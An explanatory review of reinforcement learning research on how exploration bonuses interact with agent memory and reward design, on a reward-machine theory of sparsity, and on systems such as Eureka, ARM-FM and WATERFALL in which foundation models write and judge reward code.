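b = φ(oₜ)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(oₜ), where C = λI + Σᵢ φ(oᵢ) φ(oᵢ)ᵀ

with the sum running over the earlier observations of the episode. The matrix C records which directions those observations have already covered, and λI keeps it invertible. If φ simply identifies the agent's cell and λ = 1, the agent earns 1 on its first visit to a cell, 1/2 on its second and 1/3 on its third. The counts start again with each episode.

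*Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces E3B, a method designed for observations that never repeat exactly. Plain counting works in simple gridworlds, but a clock on the screen makes every observation new. E3B trains an encoder φ by having a second network predict, from two consecutive encodings, which action the agent took between them. This encourages φ to drop details that the agent can't affect.

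NovelD rewards the agent for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory:

b = max(w(oₜ₊₁) − α · w(oₜ), 0) if the agent sees oₜ₊₁ for the first time in this episode, and 0 otherwise

Here w measures novelty over the whole of training. One network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network, and w is its error, which shrinks as an observation becomes familiar. *BeBold* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the method, interprets w as roughly 1 divided by the number of visits. With α = 1, stepping from a cell visited 100 times into one visited 4 times would earn 1/4 − 1/100 = 0.24. Taking the maximum with 0 means the agent loses nothing by returning to familiar cells, and the first-visit rule stops it from collecting more reward by stepping back and forth between familiar and unfamiliar cells.

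Malegaonkar and colleagues multiplied either bonus by 0.03 and added it to the task's reward. Neither bonus is potential-based, so neither is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Both depend on observations and not on the policy's memory, so on the invisible path an agent earns the bonus for reaching a new cell whether or not it later remembers what happened there.

### Where the bonus helped

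The table shows average success rates without a bonus and with E3B. NovelD led to the same general pattern.

| Network | Path, no bonus | Path, E3B | Cue, no bonus | Cue, E3B | Sequence, no bonus | Sequence, E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
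| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the path task, the bonus widened the initially small performance differences among the five networks with memory, an effect the researchers call amplification. Their explanation is that the bonus leads every agent to try more cells, but only an agent that remembers the results can use them. The performance of the network without memory is consistent with this. The E3B bonus led it to seek new cells, but because it couldn't learn from its falls, it lost even the few successes it had achieved by wandering.

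No single ranking of the networks by memory capacity fits all three tasks, although the researchers attribute the different gains to capacity. GRU and LSTM did best on the sequence task, which requires storing ten symbols exactly, while RetNet never learned it. A network that is good at recording which cells are safe may still be poor at storing an exact list.

GRU's low score on the path may also reflect its training more than its design. In experiments by Pleines and colleagues, GRU agents learned MysteryPath well, and LSTM agents with untuned settings completed 90% of the path on average. Those agents trained for much longer and also earned a reward of 0.1 for each new path cell. On a grid version with the start and goal visible, even an agent without memory succeeded about 29% of the time, more than GRU with a bonus in the later study. Part of that difference probably comes from the scoring.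 An agent without memory that always takes its most probable action will repeat the same wrong step after every fall, while one that acts partly at random may get past it. Still, 0.18 is better read as GRU's result after 20 million steps than as its limit. The size of the bonus is a less likely cause of the low score, since varying it tenfold did not raise GRU's success.

On the cue task, the E3B bonus narrowed the performance gap between the networks. GRU, LSTM and RetNet chose at random without it, but all 30 of their runs reached at least 0.68 with it. The researchers call this equalization. They explain that the agent has to remember only one bit, which any of these networks can hold, so success depends on whether the agent goes to look at the object.

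State probes complicate this explanation because they could usually decode the object's identity from the memories of GRU and LSTM agents trained without a bonus. So these agents had seen the object in at least some episodes but still chose at random. An untrained network's memory also contained this information. The bonus may therefore help mainly by making the agent see the object more often, which would make the object's connection to the reward easier to learn. The probes covered only two runs per condition.

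The E3B bonus did not raise Mamba-2's average final success rate, although all ten runs with it held a success rate of 0.75 at some point. They typically reached that level after 1.3 million steps, compared with 5.3 million without a bonus, but three of them had fallen below 0.6 by the end.

On the sequence task, no bonus changed any network's success by more than 0.08.

### Changing what the reward pays for

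All three tasks give most agents a reward only at the end, so how often the reward arrives can't explain why the same bonus had three different effects. Malegaonkar and colleagues therefore kept the path task fixed and changed only its reward. They compared the original reward with three others:

- The aligned reward also pays 0.1 for each step of forward progress along the path.
- The distractor reward also pays about 0.0008 each time the agent re-enters a cell it already knows.
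- The penalty reward also charges 1/128, or about 0.008, for each step off the path.

| Reward | GRU, no bonus | GRU, E3B | RetNet, no bonus | RetNet, E3B | GatedDeltaNet, no bonus | GatedDeltaNet, E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Aligned | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Distractor | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
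| Penalty | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

Rewarding real progress helped RetNet and GatedDeltaNet more than either bonus had with the original reward. An agent that remembers the path and moves one cell further along it now receives a reward immediately, so training can strengthen that memory long before the agent reaches the goal.

Adding E3B to the aligned reward made four of the five networks with memory worse. E3B gives a bonus on every step, including steps that lead away from the path, so it interferes with a reward that already points the right way. NovelD's bonus is about a tenth as large on average and interfered less, even raising GatedDeltaNet from 0.67 to 0.82. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026), a small language model learning to solve maths problems also did worse when the researchers added a novelty bonus directly to its reward. When they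 instead used an elliptical bonus like E3B's to train separate explorers, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 45.6 to 48.1.

The distractor reward shows that rewarding an agent often is not enough. An agent can collect this reward by moving around on cells it already knows, and the agents without a bonus did this and mostly stopped reaching the goal. This strategy is poor even under the distractor reward. With a discount factor of 0.995, revisiting cells forever would return at most 0.0008/0.005, or about 0.16, while reaching the goal gives 1. With E3B, the agents succeeded about as often as they had with the original reward.

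The researchers describe the distractor as matched to the aligned reward in density, meaning that the agent receives both equally often. But each distractor reward is 128 times smaller, so the two rewards differ in size as well as purpose, which weakens the claim that only the purpose matters. A distractor reward of 0.1 per revisit would not have been a fair test either, because revisiting cells would then have brought more reward than reaching the goal.

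An agent's memory can also be trained by prediction instead of by reward for progress. In *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019) used two gridworlds in which an agent has to pick up a key and then go through a door, but cannot see whether it has the key. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next observation and fed its memory to a Q-learning agent, which earned 0.5 on one layout and 0.3 on the other, as much as a planner that knew the true state. A recurrent Q-network that learned its memory from rewards alone scored −9.75 and −5.63, even though it received 0.5 for picking up the key. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1, so a score near −10 means roughly a hundred steps without getting through the door.

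### How a small penalty ended exploration

The penalty reward had the most drastic effect. Without a bonus, all six networks ended with a success rate of zero. During the last 80% of training, a typical agent never fell, never reached the goal, and used all 128 steps of every episode. Its actions were still quite random, but it moved only among cells it had found to be safe.

This happens because the agent learns about the losses long before it learns about the goal. Early in training, nearly every attempt at a new cell ends in a small loss, while staying on known cells loses nothing. The agent therefore becomes less likely to try new cells, and so less likely to find the goal and discover that it was worth the losses. Once the agent stops trying, it gathers no experience that could correct the mistake.

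Malegaonkar and colleagues call the falls avoidable and conclude that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged. That conclusion strictly holds only for an agent that already knows the path. Because the path is new in each episode, even an ideal agent has to fall sometimes. The penalty could therefore slightly change the order in which it should try cells, but it is too small to justify giving up. GatedDeltaNet with E3B fell about seven times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.055, and reached the goal in more than half of its episodes.

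They also report that agents without a bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps, and so never had a success to learn from. Their own numbers make this doubtful. In 11 of the 12 runs with a bonus that they list, the first success came before the agent's first training update at step 8,192. If those step counts are right, the bonus can't have caused the early successes, and untrained agents without a bonus should have reached the goal about as often. Those agents may have reached it a few times at the start, then learned to avoid falls before they learned anything useful from the successes.

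Both bonuses ended the freeze. Over all steps, E3B's bonus averaged 2.6 times the penalty and NovelD's only 0.3 times, yet GatedDeltaNet recovered equally well with either. The researchers infer that a bonus doesn't have to outweigh the penalty. But NovelD rewards only first visits, so its bonus is zero on most steps. If the agent enters a new cell on fewer than three steps in ten, the average bonus for a new cell is larger than the penalty for a fall. The averages therefore don't rule out the simpler explanation that the bonus made trying new cells rewarding on balance.

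On the cue task, a penalty of 1/845 per move did not stop the agents. The researchers attribute this to the lack of an equivalent place where the agent can stay without penalty. Yet their appendix describes an action called "done" that carries no penalty and lets the agent wait. A better explanation may be that guessing at the junction already succeeds half the time. Fifty moves incur a total penalty of only about 0.06, so from the beginning, an agent that walks to the junction and guesses gains much more reward on average than it loses in penalties.

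Penalties can also speed up exploration. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) recommends penalizing every step, because an agent whose estimates start at zero will then prefer actions it has not yet tried. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026), a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and with a penalty of 1 per step, exploration no longer held back learning. These penalties apply wherever the agent goes until it reaches the goal, but on the invisible path only the steps that explore are penalized, so the agent can avoid the penalty by not exploring.

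### Rewards that leave the memory untrained

Malegaonkar and colleagues use reward machines to define two kinds of reward sparsity that don't depend on how often the agent is rewarded. A reward is structurally sparse if a reward machine can reproduce it without storing the information the agent needs to remember. It is potentially sparse if choosing the action with the highest immediate reward leads to worse results than a shaped reward would.

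The formal version of structural sparsity starts with machines that read only observations and actions. Such a machine encodes a task if its rewards r̃ have the same expected discounted total as the true rewards r under every policy π that depends on the observed history:

E^π[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ] = E^π[Σₜ γᵗ r̃ₜ]

The reward is structurally dense if at least one machine encodes the task and every machine that encodes it is perfect, meaning that the machine predicts what comes next as well as the full history allows. Otherwise, the reward is structurally sparse.

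The path task fails this test because a machine with a single unfinished state reproduces every reward. The machine gives a reward of 1 when the agent appears on the goal and 0 otherwise. It records nothing about the path, much like the one-state machine in the cookie domain.

The proof uses a path task shrunk to one choice. The agent goes left or right, one side is a trap, and falling returns it to a spot where it can choose again. After one fall, going left is certain to fail if the agent fell on the left and certain to succeed if it fell on the right. The observation and the machine's state are the same in both cases, so the machine can't predict the result and is not perfect.

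Potential sparsity concerns the choice of actions. For a machine state u, observation o and action a, the shaped value of one step is

q^φ(o, u, a) = Σ P(o′ | o, u, a) · [δᵣ(u, L(o, a, o′)) + γφ(u′, o′) − φ(u, o)]

where the sum runs over the possible next observations o′, u′ is the next machine state, and φ is now a potential function. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest value and chooses at random between ties. With φ = 0, it looks only at the immediate reward. The reward is potentially sparse if some other φ gives a greedy agent a higher true return.

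In a simplified cue task, one of four opening actions looks at the object and the other three lead straight to the junction. None gives an immediate reward, so the greedy agent chooses at random. It looks at the object a quarter of the time and then succeeds. Otherwise it guesses at the junction and is right half the time. Ignoring the discount, its expected reward is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.625, compared with 1 for an agent that always looks first. A potential that gives a higher value to having seen the object closes this gap, so the reward is potentially sparse. It is also structurally dense, because a machine with no record of the object could not determine which choice at the junction to reward.

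### What the theorem explains

The main theorem states that if a reward is dense in both senses, the greedy agent with φ = 0 is already optimal. The proof follows mostly from the definitions. With a perfect machine, the pairs of observation and machine state form an ordinary MDP. Using that MDP's optimal value function as the potential makes the greedy agent optimal. If the greedy agent did worse with φ = 0 than with this potential, the reward would be potentially sparse, which contradicts the assumption.

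The theorem covers only one of the task and reward combinations in the experiments, the version of TinyReproduce that pays 1/10 for each correct symbol. The other version pays for all the correct symbols when the episode ends. After five correct symbols, a deliberate mistake ends the episode and earns 0.5 at once, while a correct answer earns nothing yet, so the greedy agent fails on purpose. The researchers prove separately that a bonus based on the observations so far can't change which policies are best in this version. An agent that answers correctly for longer sees everything that a less successful agent sees, so it collects at least as much bonus.

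These results are consistent with the lack of any effect on the sequence task, but they only concern which policy is best, not whether a network can learn it. RetNet and Mamba-2 failed almost completely on a reward for which the greedy policy is optimal. The theorem also doesn't explain amplification or equalization. The researchers attribute both to how much the agent has to remember after exploring, but this is their interpretation of the experiments and they don't prove it.

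The definition of structural sparsity also depends on whether the agent can see that it has succeeded, which seems irrelevant to learning. The one-state machine works for the path because the agent can see when it has reached the goal. If the last frame of the cue task showed a green light after a correct choice, a one-state machine could give a reward of 1 for the light without storing the object, and the reward would become structurally sparse. The agent would still get the same reward for the same choices and need the same single bit of memory, so there is little reason to expect the bonus to work differently.

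A similar problem affects the aligned reward, which the researchers classify as structurally dense. To reward forward progress, a machine has to track which cells the agent has already reached, but not which cells made the agent fall. By the argument for the original path task, such a machine would not be perfect and the aligned reward would be structurally sparse. The experiments still show that rewarding progress helps, but the formal definition does not seem to explain why.

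Malegaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that their classifications apply to simplified versions of the tasks. In the real cue task, the cells of the corridor look alike, so even the machine that records the object can't predict the next observation, and the reward counts as structurally sparse. For some tasks, no finite machine exists. In their example, an agent takes any number of unreliable looks at a hidden coin before betting on it. Each look that agrees with the others slightly raises the agent's chance of winning, so a machine that gives the expected winnings as reward needs a new state for every additional look.

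The experiments used one training algorithm, tasks with few actions, and bonuses that depend only on observations. They left out transformers, which keep a growing record of past observations instead of a fixed-size memory and would probably do well on the sequence task. A bonus that depended on the agent's memory might behave differently on the path, where returning to a familiar cell to try a new direction is often right but earns little or nothing from E3B and NovelD.

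## Locked rooms and concealed buttons: rewards written as code by language and vision models

In most of the experiments so far, a person decided what the agent would be rewarded for, even if the agent then had to reconstruct the rule. A foundation model, a large model pretrained on text, code or images, can also write the reward as a program. Systems that do this differ in how much information about the task the model needs beforehand.

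### Rewards written from a description

In *Eureka* (2023), an early example, GPT-4 wrote reward code for simulated robots, given the environment's code and a description of the task. After each round of training, it revised the reward using statistics such as the success rate. Its rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in the Isaac benchmark and on 15 of 20 in the Dexterity benchmark. Most of them correlated only weakly with the human rewards, so GPT-4 was not just reproducing what an expert would have written.

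In *ARM-FM* (Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes a whole reward machine from a description of the task and a picture of the environment. It also writes Python code for the labelling function and an instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model criticises the draft over several rounds, and a person can take over as critic. During training, the policy receives the current instruction as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The policy can therefore apply what it learns about blue keys to red ones.

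On three hard MiniGrid tasks with locked doors, a deep Q-learning agent with a generated reward machine earned near-perfect rewards, while the same algorithm without the machine made no progress, even with a curiosity bonus. But a person had helped with some of the machines. In KeyCorridor, one of the three tasks, the first machine gave too few rewards, so the person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms. In another task, the machine had no transition for dropping the key. In robot-arm tasks, the robot learned to grip an object but not to move it to its destination until a person rescaled the rewards.

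Castanyer and colleagues also trained one agent on up to ten tasks at once, to separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of seeing its progress. With the machine-written rewards but no instructions, the agent struggled because it didn't know which stage of a task it was in. With only the instructions, it received too little reward to learn from. With both, its success rate stayed high on all ten tasks.

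The paper also argues that the generated rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged, because no loop in the machine has a positive total reward and the final reward outweighs all the others. These conditions stop the agent from collecting rewards forever, but they don't guarantee that the best route stays best. Suppose γ is 0.9, picking up a key gives a reward of 0.1 and reaching the goal gives 1. One route picks up a key on step 1 and reaches the goal on step 11. Another picks up a different key on step 9 and reaches the goal on step 10. Under the original reward, the second route is better, with a discounted return of 0.39 against 0.35. With the key reward added, the first route is better, with 0.45 against 0.43. Exact potential-based shaping would have preserved the original order.

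Code that detects a key is easy to write if it can look up the key's position, but much harder if it has only camera images. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trains the detectors instead, without a foundation model. A person supplies the reward machine and a fixed set of recorded episodes, labelled at every step with the propositions that are true. The agent trains a classifier on these recordings and uses the classifier's output to compute both the machine state and its own rewards. Unlike in the gold-mining experiments, the agent needs no true rewards during reinforcement learning. In an image-based gridworld and a simulated robotics task, agents learned behaviours that never appeared in the recordings, while methods that tried to link whole task descriptions directly to behaviour failed.

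### The same information for the writer and the agent

All three systems depend on someone who knows the task. In WATERFALL, Triantafyllidis and colleagues instead require the reward writer to have no more information than the agent, a rule they call strict observability parity. At step t, the writer may use

(the agent's observations and actions so far) + Kₜ

where Kₜ is the set of facts that the environment has revealed through interaction. It can only grow. A locked chamber's contents, for example, enter Kₜ when the agent unlocks the door.

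In their robot task, pressing a visible button opens a cover, and pressing a second button underneath completes the task. A reward writer that knows about the second button can reward the robot for pressing the first and then for moving towards the second. That removes the hardest part of the problem, which is discovering that pressing the first button is useful. If the robot then succeeds, nobody can tell whether the system discovered the solution or just turned a known one into code.

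The rule allows the reward writer to see a task description if the agent receives it too. WATERFALL's experiments are stricter and give a goal to neither the writer nor the agent. Whether a reward follows the rule is separate from whether it could work on a real robot, because a writer that knows everything can still produce a reward that uses only real sensor readings.

### Ten reward programs and a tournament

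WATERFALL first gives a vision-language model one picture of the environment and a code template that contains the agent's observations and actions. The template omits the task, the true reward and the length of an episode. The model writes ten reward programs, each from a prompt with a different persona. For example, the "Pessimist" relies on penalties and the "Mathematician" uses potential-based shaping. Programs that fail an automatic check or a review by a model go back for repair.

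Ten PPO agents with different random seeds then train on each program in the gridworlds, and five train on each program in the robot task. In the gridworlds, WATERFALL pauses training after 1 million steps, after 10 million, and every 10 million after that. For each program, it records three episodes from the agent with the median return. The recordings contain the first and last frames plus frames at fixed intervals, so the timing of the frames doesn't indicate which events are important.

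A vision model compares the programs two at a time. It sees recordings of each program's agent, without returns or success rates, and chooses the agent that seems closer to achieving a goal the model has to infer. The matches follow the Swiss system from chess, in which players meet opponents with similar scores and never play the same one twice. A win is worth one point, and the total score of a program's opponents breaks ties. Ten programs play at most 25 matches over five rounds, compared with 45 if every program played every other.

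After the tournament, a model reviews each program's code, history and results, along with the first and last frames of its episodes. It can let training continue, drop the program, mark the task as solved, or revise the code. A revision either corrects the reward or adds an incentive to explore, and can draw on up to three of the leading programs. The agents keep what they have learned and continue training with the revised reward.

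### Four environments with something to uncover

| Environment | What the agent has to do | What the partially observable version hides |
|---|---|---|
| Locked Room (13 by 13 cells) | find a key and unlock the room that contains a chest | everything outside a small area in front of the agent |
| Dark Corridor (9 by 9) | use a key, a bucket and a sword to clear a door, a fire and an enemy | everything beyond the few cells ahead and beside the agent |
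| Medusa's Revenge (19 by 19) | unlock a second chamber, pick up a mirror and defeat a guardian that emits a deadly ray | the second chamber, until the door is open |
| Robot button task | press one button to open a cover, then press the button underneath | the second button, until the cover is open |

In the fully observable versions of the gridworlds, the agent and the reward writer have the positions of the important objects from the start. The robot task has no such version because the solid cover would block any camera's view. Medusa's Revenge also has a decoy chest near the start that ends the episode in failure.

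The agent can see much of its progress even in the partially observable versions. In Medusa's Revenge, it observes whether it has the key. In the robot task, a traffic light turns from red to yellow to green as the robot presses the buttons, so the light serves the same purpose as a machine state. The agent mainly lacks knowledge of what the stages are. The Dark Corridor is more like the earlier cases, because the agent has to remember which obstacles remain while it fetches tools from other arms of the corridor. Its policy there has recurrent memory.

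A reward program can keep its own record of progress, for instance to reward an event only once, but WATERFALL doesn't let the program add that record to the agent's observations. The reward can therefore be non-Markovian from the agent's point of view. ARM-FM reduces this problem by giving the policy the current instruction.

### Results against better-informed systems

Triantafyllidis and colleagues compared WATERFALL with PPO trained on the true reward alone, which arrives only at the end of an episode, and with PPO plus each of three exploration bonuses. They also tested Eureka, Text2Reward, Language to Rewards and Code as Reward, four systems that write rewards. In the partially observable versions, all four had information that WATERFALL lacked.

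| System | Information about the goal | Hidden objects described in advance | Feedback for revising the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward | written instruction | yes | none |
| Language to Rewards | written instruction | yes | none |
| Code as Reward | picture of the goal | yes | none |
| Eureka | written description | no | statistics, including true success rates |
| WATERFALL | none | no | recordings of the agents |

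Each system wrote ten initial programs. For the baselines, the researchers reported the program with the highest true success rate, while WATERFALL had to choose using its own judge. Even so, in the partially observable versions, WATERFALL's agents succeeded more often and learned faster than those of every baseline, except Language to Rewards in the Locked Room.

Several baselines did better in the fully observable versions. The researchers take this as evidence that extra information makes the reward easier to write. That can't explain any improvement by the three systems that write a reward only once, because they knew about the hidden objects in both versions. But their agents could see more in the fully observable versions. A more direct test of the rule would be to give WATERFALL a description of the hidden objects and measure how much faster its agents learned.

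The size of the lead is uncertain for two reasons. Every method used PPO settings taken from WATERFALL, which may have suited WATERFALL's rewards better than those of the other methods. Each method also had only one set of starting programs per environment, so repeating the training with different seeds does not show how much the results would vary if the rewards were written again.

WATERFALL's model calls cost more, but it used less simulation. Over all seven environment versions, its calls cost $228, compared with $96 for Eureka and about $20 for each of the others. Its agents took 9.9 billion steps in total, while Eureka's took 44.7 billion. Much of this reduction comes from dropping weak programs and stopping once the judge rates the task as solved. Training and model calls for the partially observable Medusa's Revenge took about 20 hours on one workstation, and the calls cost $12.55.

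### Revision, images and tournaments

The researchers tested the parts of WATERFALL separately in the partially observable Medusa's Revenge. No agent trained on the first ten programs without judging or revision ever completed the task. In the full run, agents trained on two of the programs had largely solved it by 10 million steps. Only one round of revision, at 1 million steps, could have contributed to that result, and at that point agents were still failing with every program.

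When every program has a success rate of zero, the rate does not show which one to build on, but a recording can show that one agent reached the door and another went straight to the decoy. This may explain part of WATERFALL's advantage over Eureka.

A version that used text descriptions of the agent's observations instead of image recordings also learned the task, but more slowly. Its model calls cost $5.83.

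The tests of the tournament are harder to interpret. Without comparisons or borrowing between programs, the reviewing model declared the task solved after 1 million steps, although no agent had completed it. But the reviewer sees only the first and last frames of each episode, so this version also lost the frames in between, and that may have contributed to the error. In another version, a model judged all ten programs in one prompt, with the full recordings. Its agents made some progress, but the system wrongly stopped at 20 million steps.

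The researchers also compared the Swiss system with two other formats. In a knockout-style sequence, the current winner meets one new challenger at a time. This format needed fewer matches but led to worse agents, and its run did not stop until 50 million steps. A full round robin also worked but needed more matches. It selected the same top three programs as the Swiss system when both used the same recordings from 10 million steps. The Swiss run still ended with better agents, which may reflect chance differences in how the model revised the programs rather than better judging.

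### How often the judge mistakes failure for success

WATERFALL declared a program successful eleven times in the main runs. The researchers checked these decisions against the true success rates, which the system never received. They counted an agent as successful if it completed the task in at least half of its last 1,000 training episodes, and a program as successful if at least 80% of its agents did so. Ten of the eleven programs passed, as did 94 of their 105 agents. The exception was a program for the fully observable Dark Corridor, where only six of ten agents passed.

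The 50% threshold is lenient. All ten agents for one program in the Locked Room passed with success rates between 66% and 73%. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding in all three recorded episodes, so a judge could easily mistake it for a reliable agent.

The judge made more obvious mistakes early in training. In the partially observable Locked Room after 1 million steps, it labelled each program's three episodes once in every match, giving each program 15 labels. Two programs received six "success" labels each, although neither had succeeded. A third received five and had succeeded at least once. The third program ranked first in the tournament and became the only one the others could borrow from.

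In Medusa's Revenge, two programs' agents ended their episodes at a chest that turned red, probably the decoy. For each program, the judge called all three episodes successes in one match and failures in the others. Neither program entered the leading group. Repeated comparisons can correct this kind of inconsistency, but they would not correct a mistake the judge made every time.

A later test used fixed recordings from Medusa's Revenge after 10 million steps. With three episodes per program, the judge picked the better program, as measured on seven other episodes, in 169 of 180 comparisons (94%). With one episode per program, accuracy fell to 84%. These figures come from repeated tests of the same ten programs. Six of them never succeeded in the recorded episodes, so most of the possible comparisons with a right answer were between a program that sometimes succeeded and one that never did.

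Errors in individual labels were more common than errors in ranking. For GPT-5.2, the judge in the main Medusa run, surplus "success" labels made up about 10% of all labels on these recordings. The true error rate could be higher, because opposite errors for the same program cancel out in this measure. GPT-5 Mini had a surplus of 23% but still identified the two best programs in all three of its tournaments. It cost $0.52 per tournament, compared with $3.97 for GPT-5.2. The smallest models could not reliably identify the two best programs.

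Vision models were much worse at judging progress step by step. The researchers asked one model whether short transitions in Medusa's Revenge brought the agent closer to its goal, and compared the answers with a record of progress events. When the model reported progress, it was right at most 36% of the time, even when its prompt described how to score the task. Asking the model every four steps during 10 million steps of training would also cost about $82,000.

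### What the model already knows

WATERFALL's reward writer receives no goal, but its pretraining data included many games. It can guess most of the tasks from a picture by using familiar conventions: keys open doors, treasure chests are worth reaching, a bucket can put out a fire, and a mirror protects against Medusa. The researchers acknowledge this influence and say they randomised the layouts and changed the original environments to reduce reliance on memorised tasks, but objects such as keys are still recognisable.

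The code also contains hints. The researchers gave every template a neutral name and withheld the number of hidden values. But the template for Medusa's Revenge contains variables named "key", "door" and "closedChest", and the one for the robot task refers to a "visible button" and a "hidden state buffer". These names suggest there is something else to find. One persona also recommends rewarding subgoals "like picking up a key", which is a step in three of the four environments. The writer therefore has less privileged information than in the other systems, but it still starts with more than the agent has uncovered.

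The researchers note that recordings also can't determine a unique goal. The Locked Room counts as solved when the agent unlocks the room with the chest, but an observer could reasonably think the agent must also reach the chest, or that it only has to open doors. In these environments, the conventional guess was usually close enough to the true task for training to succeed. If fire were the goal and the chest a trap, the same conventions could lead the writer to reward the wrong behaviour and the judge to approve it. The decoy in Medusa's Revenge is a mild version of this test, and some of the judge's false successes occurred there.
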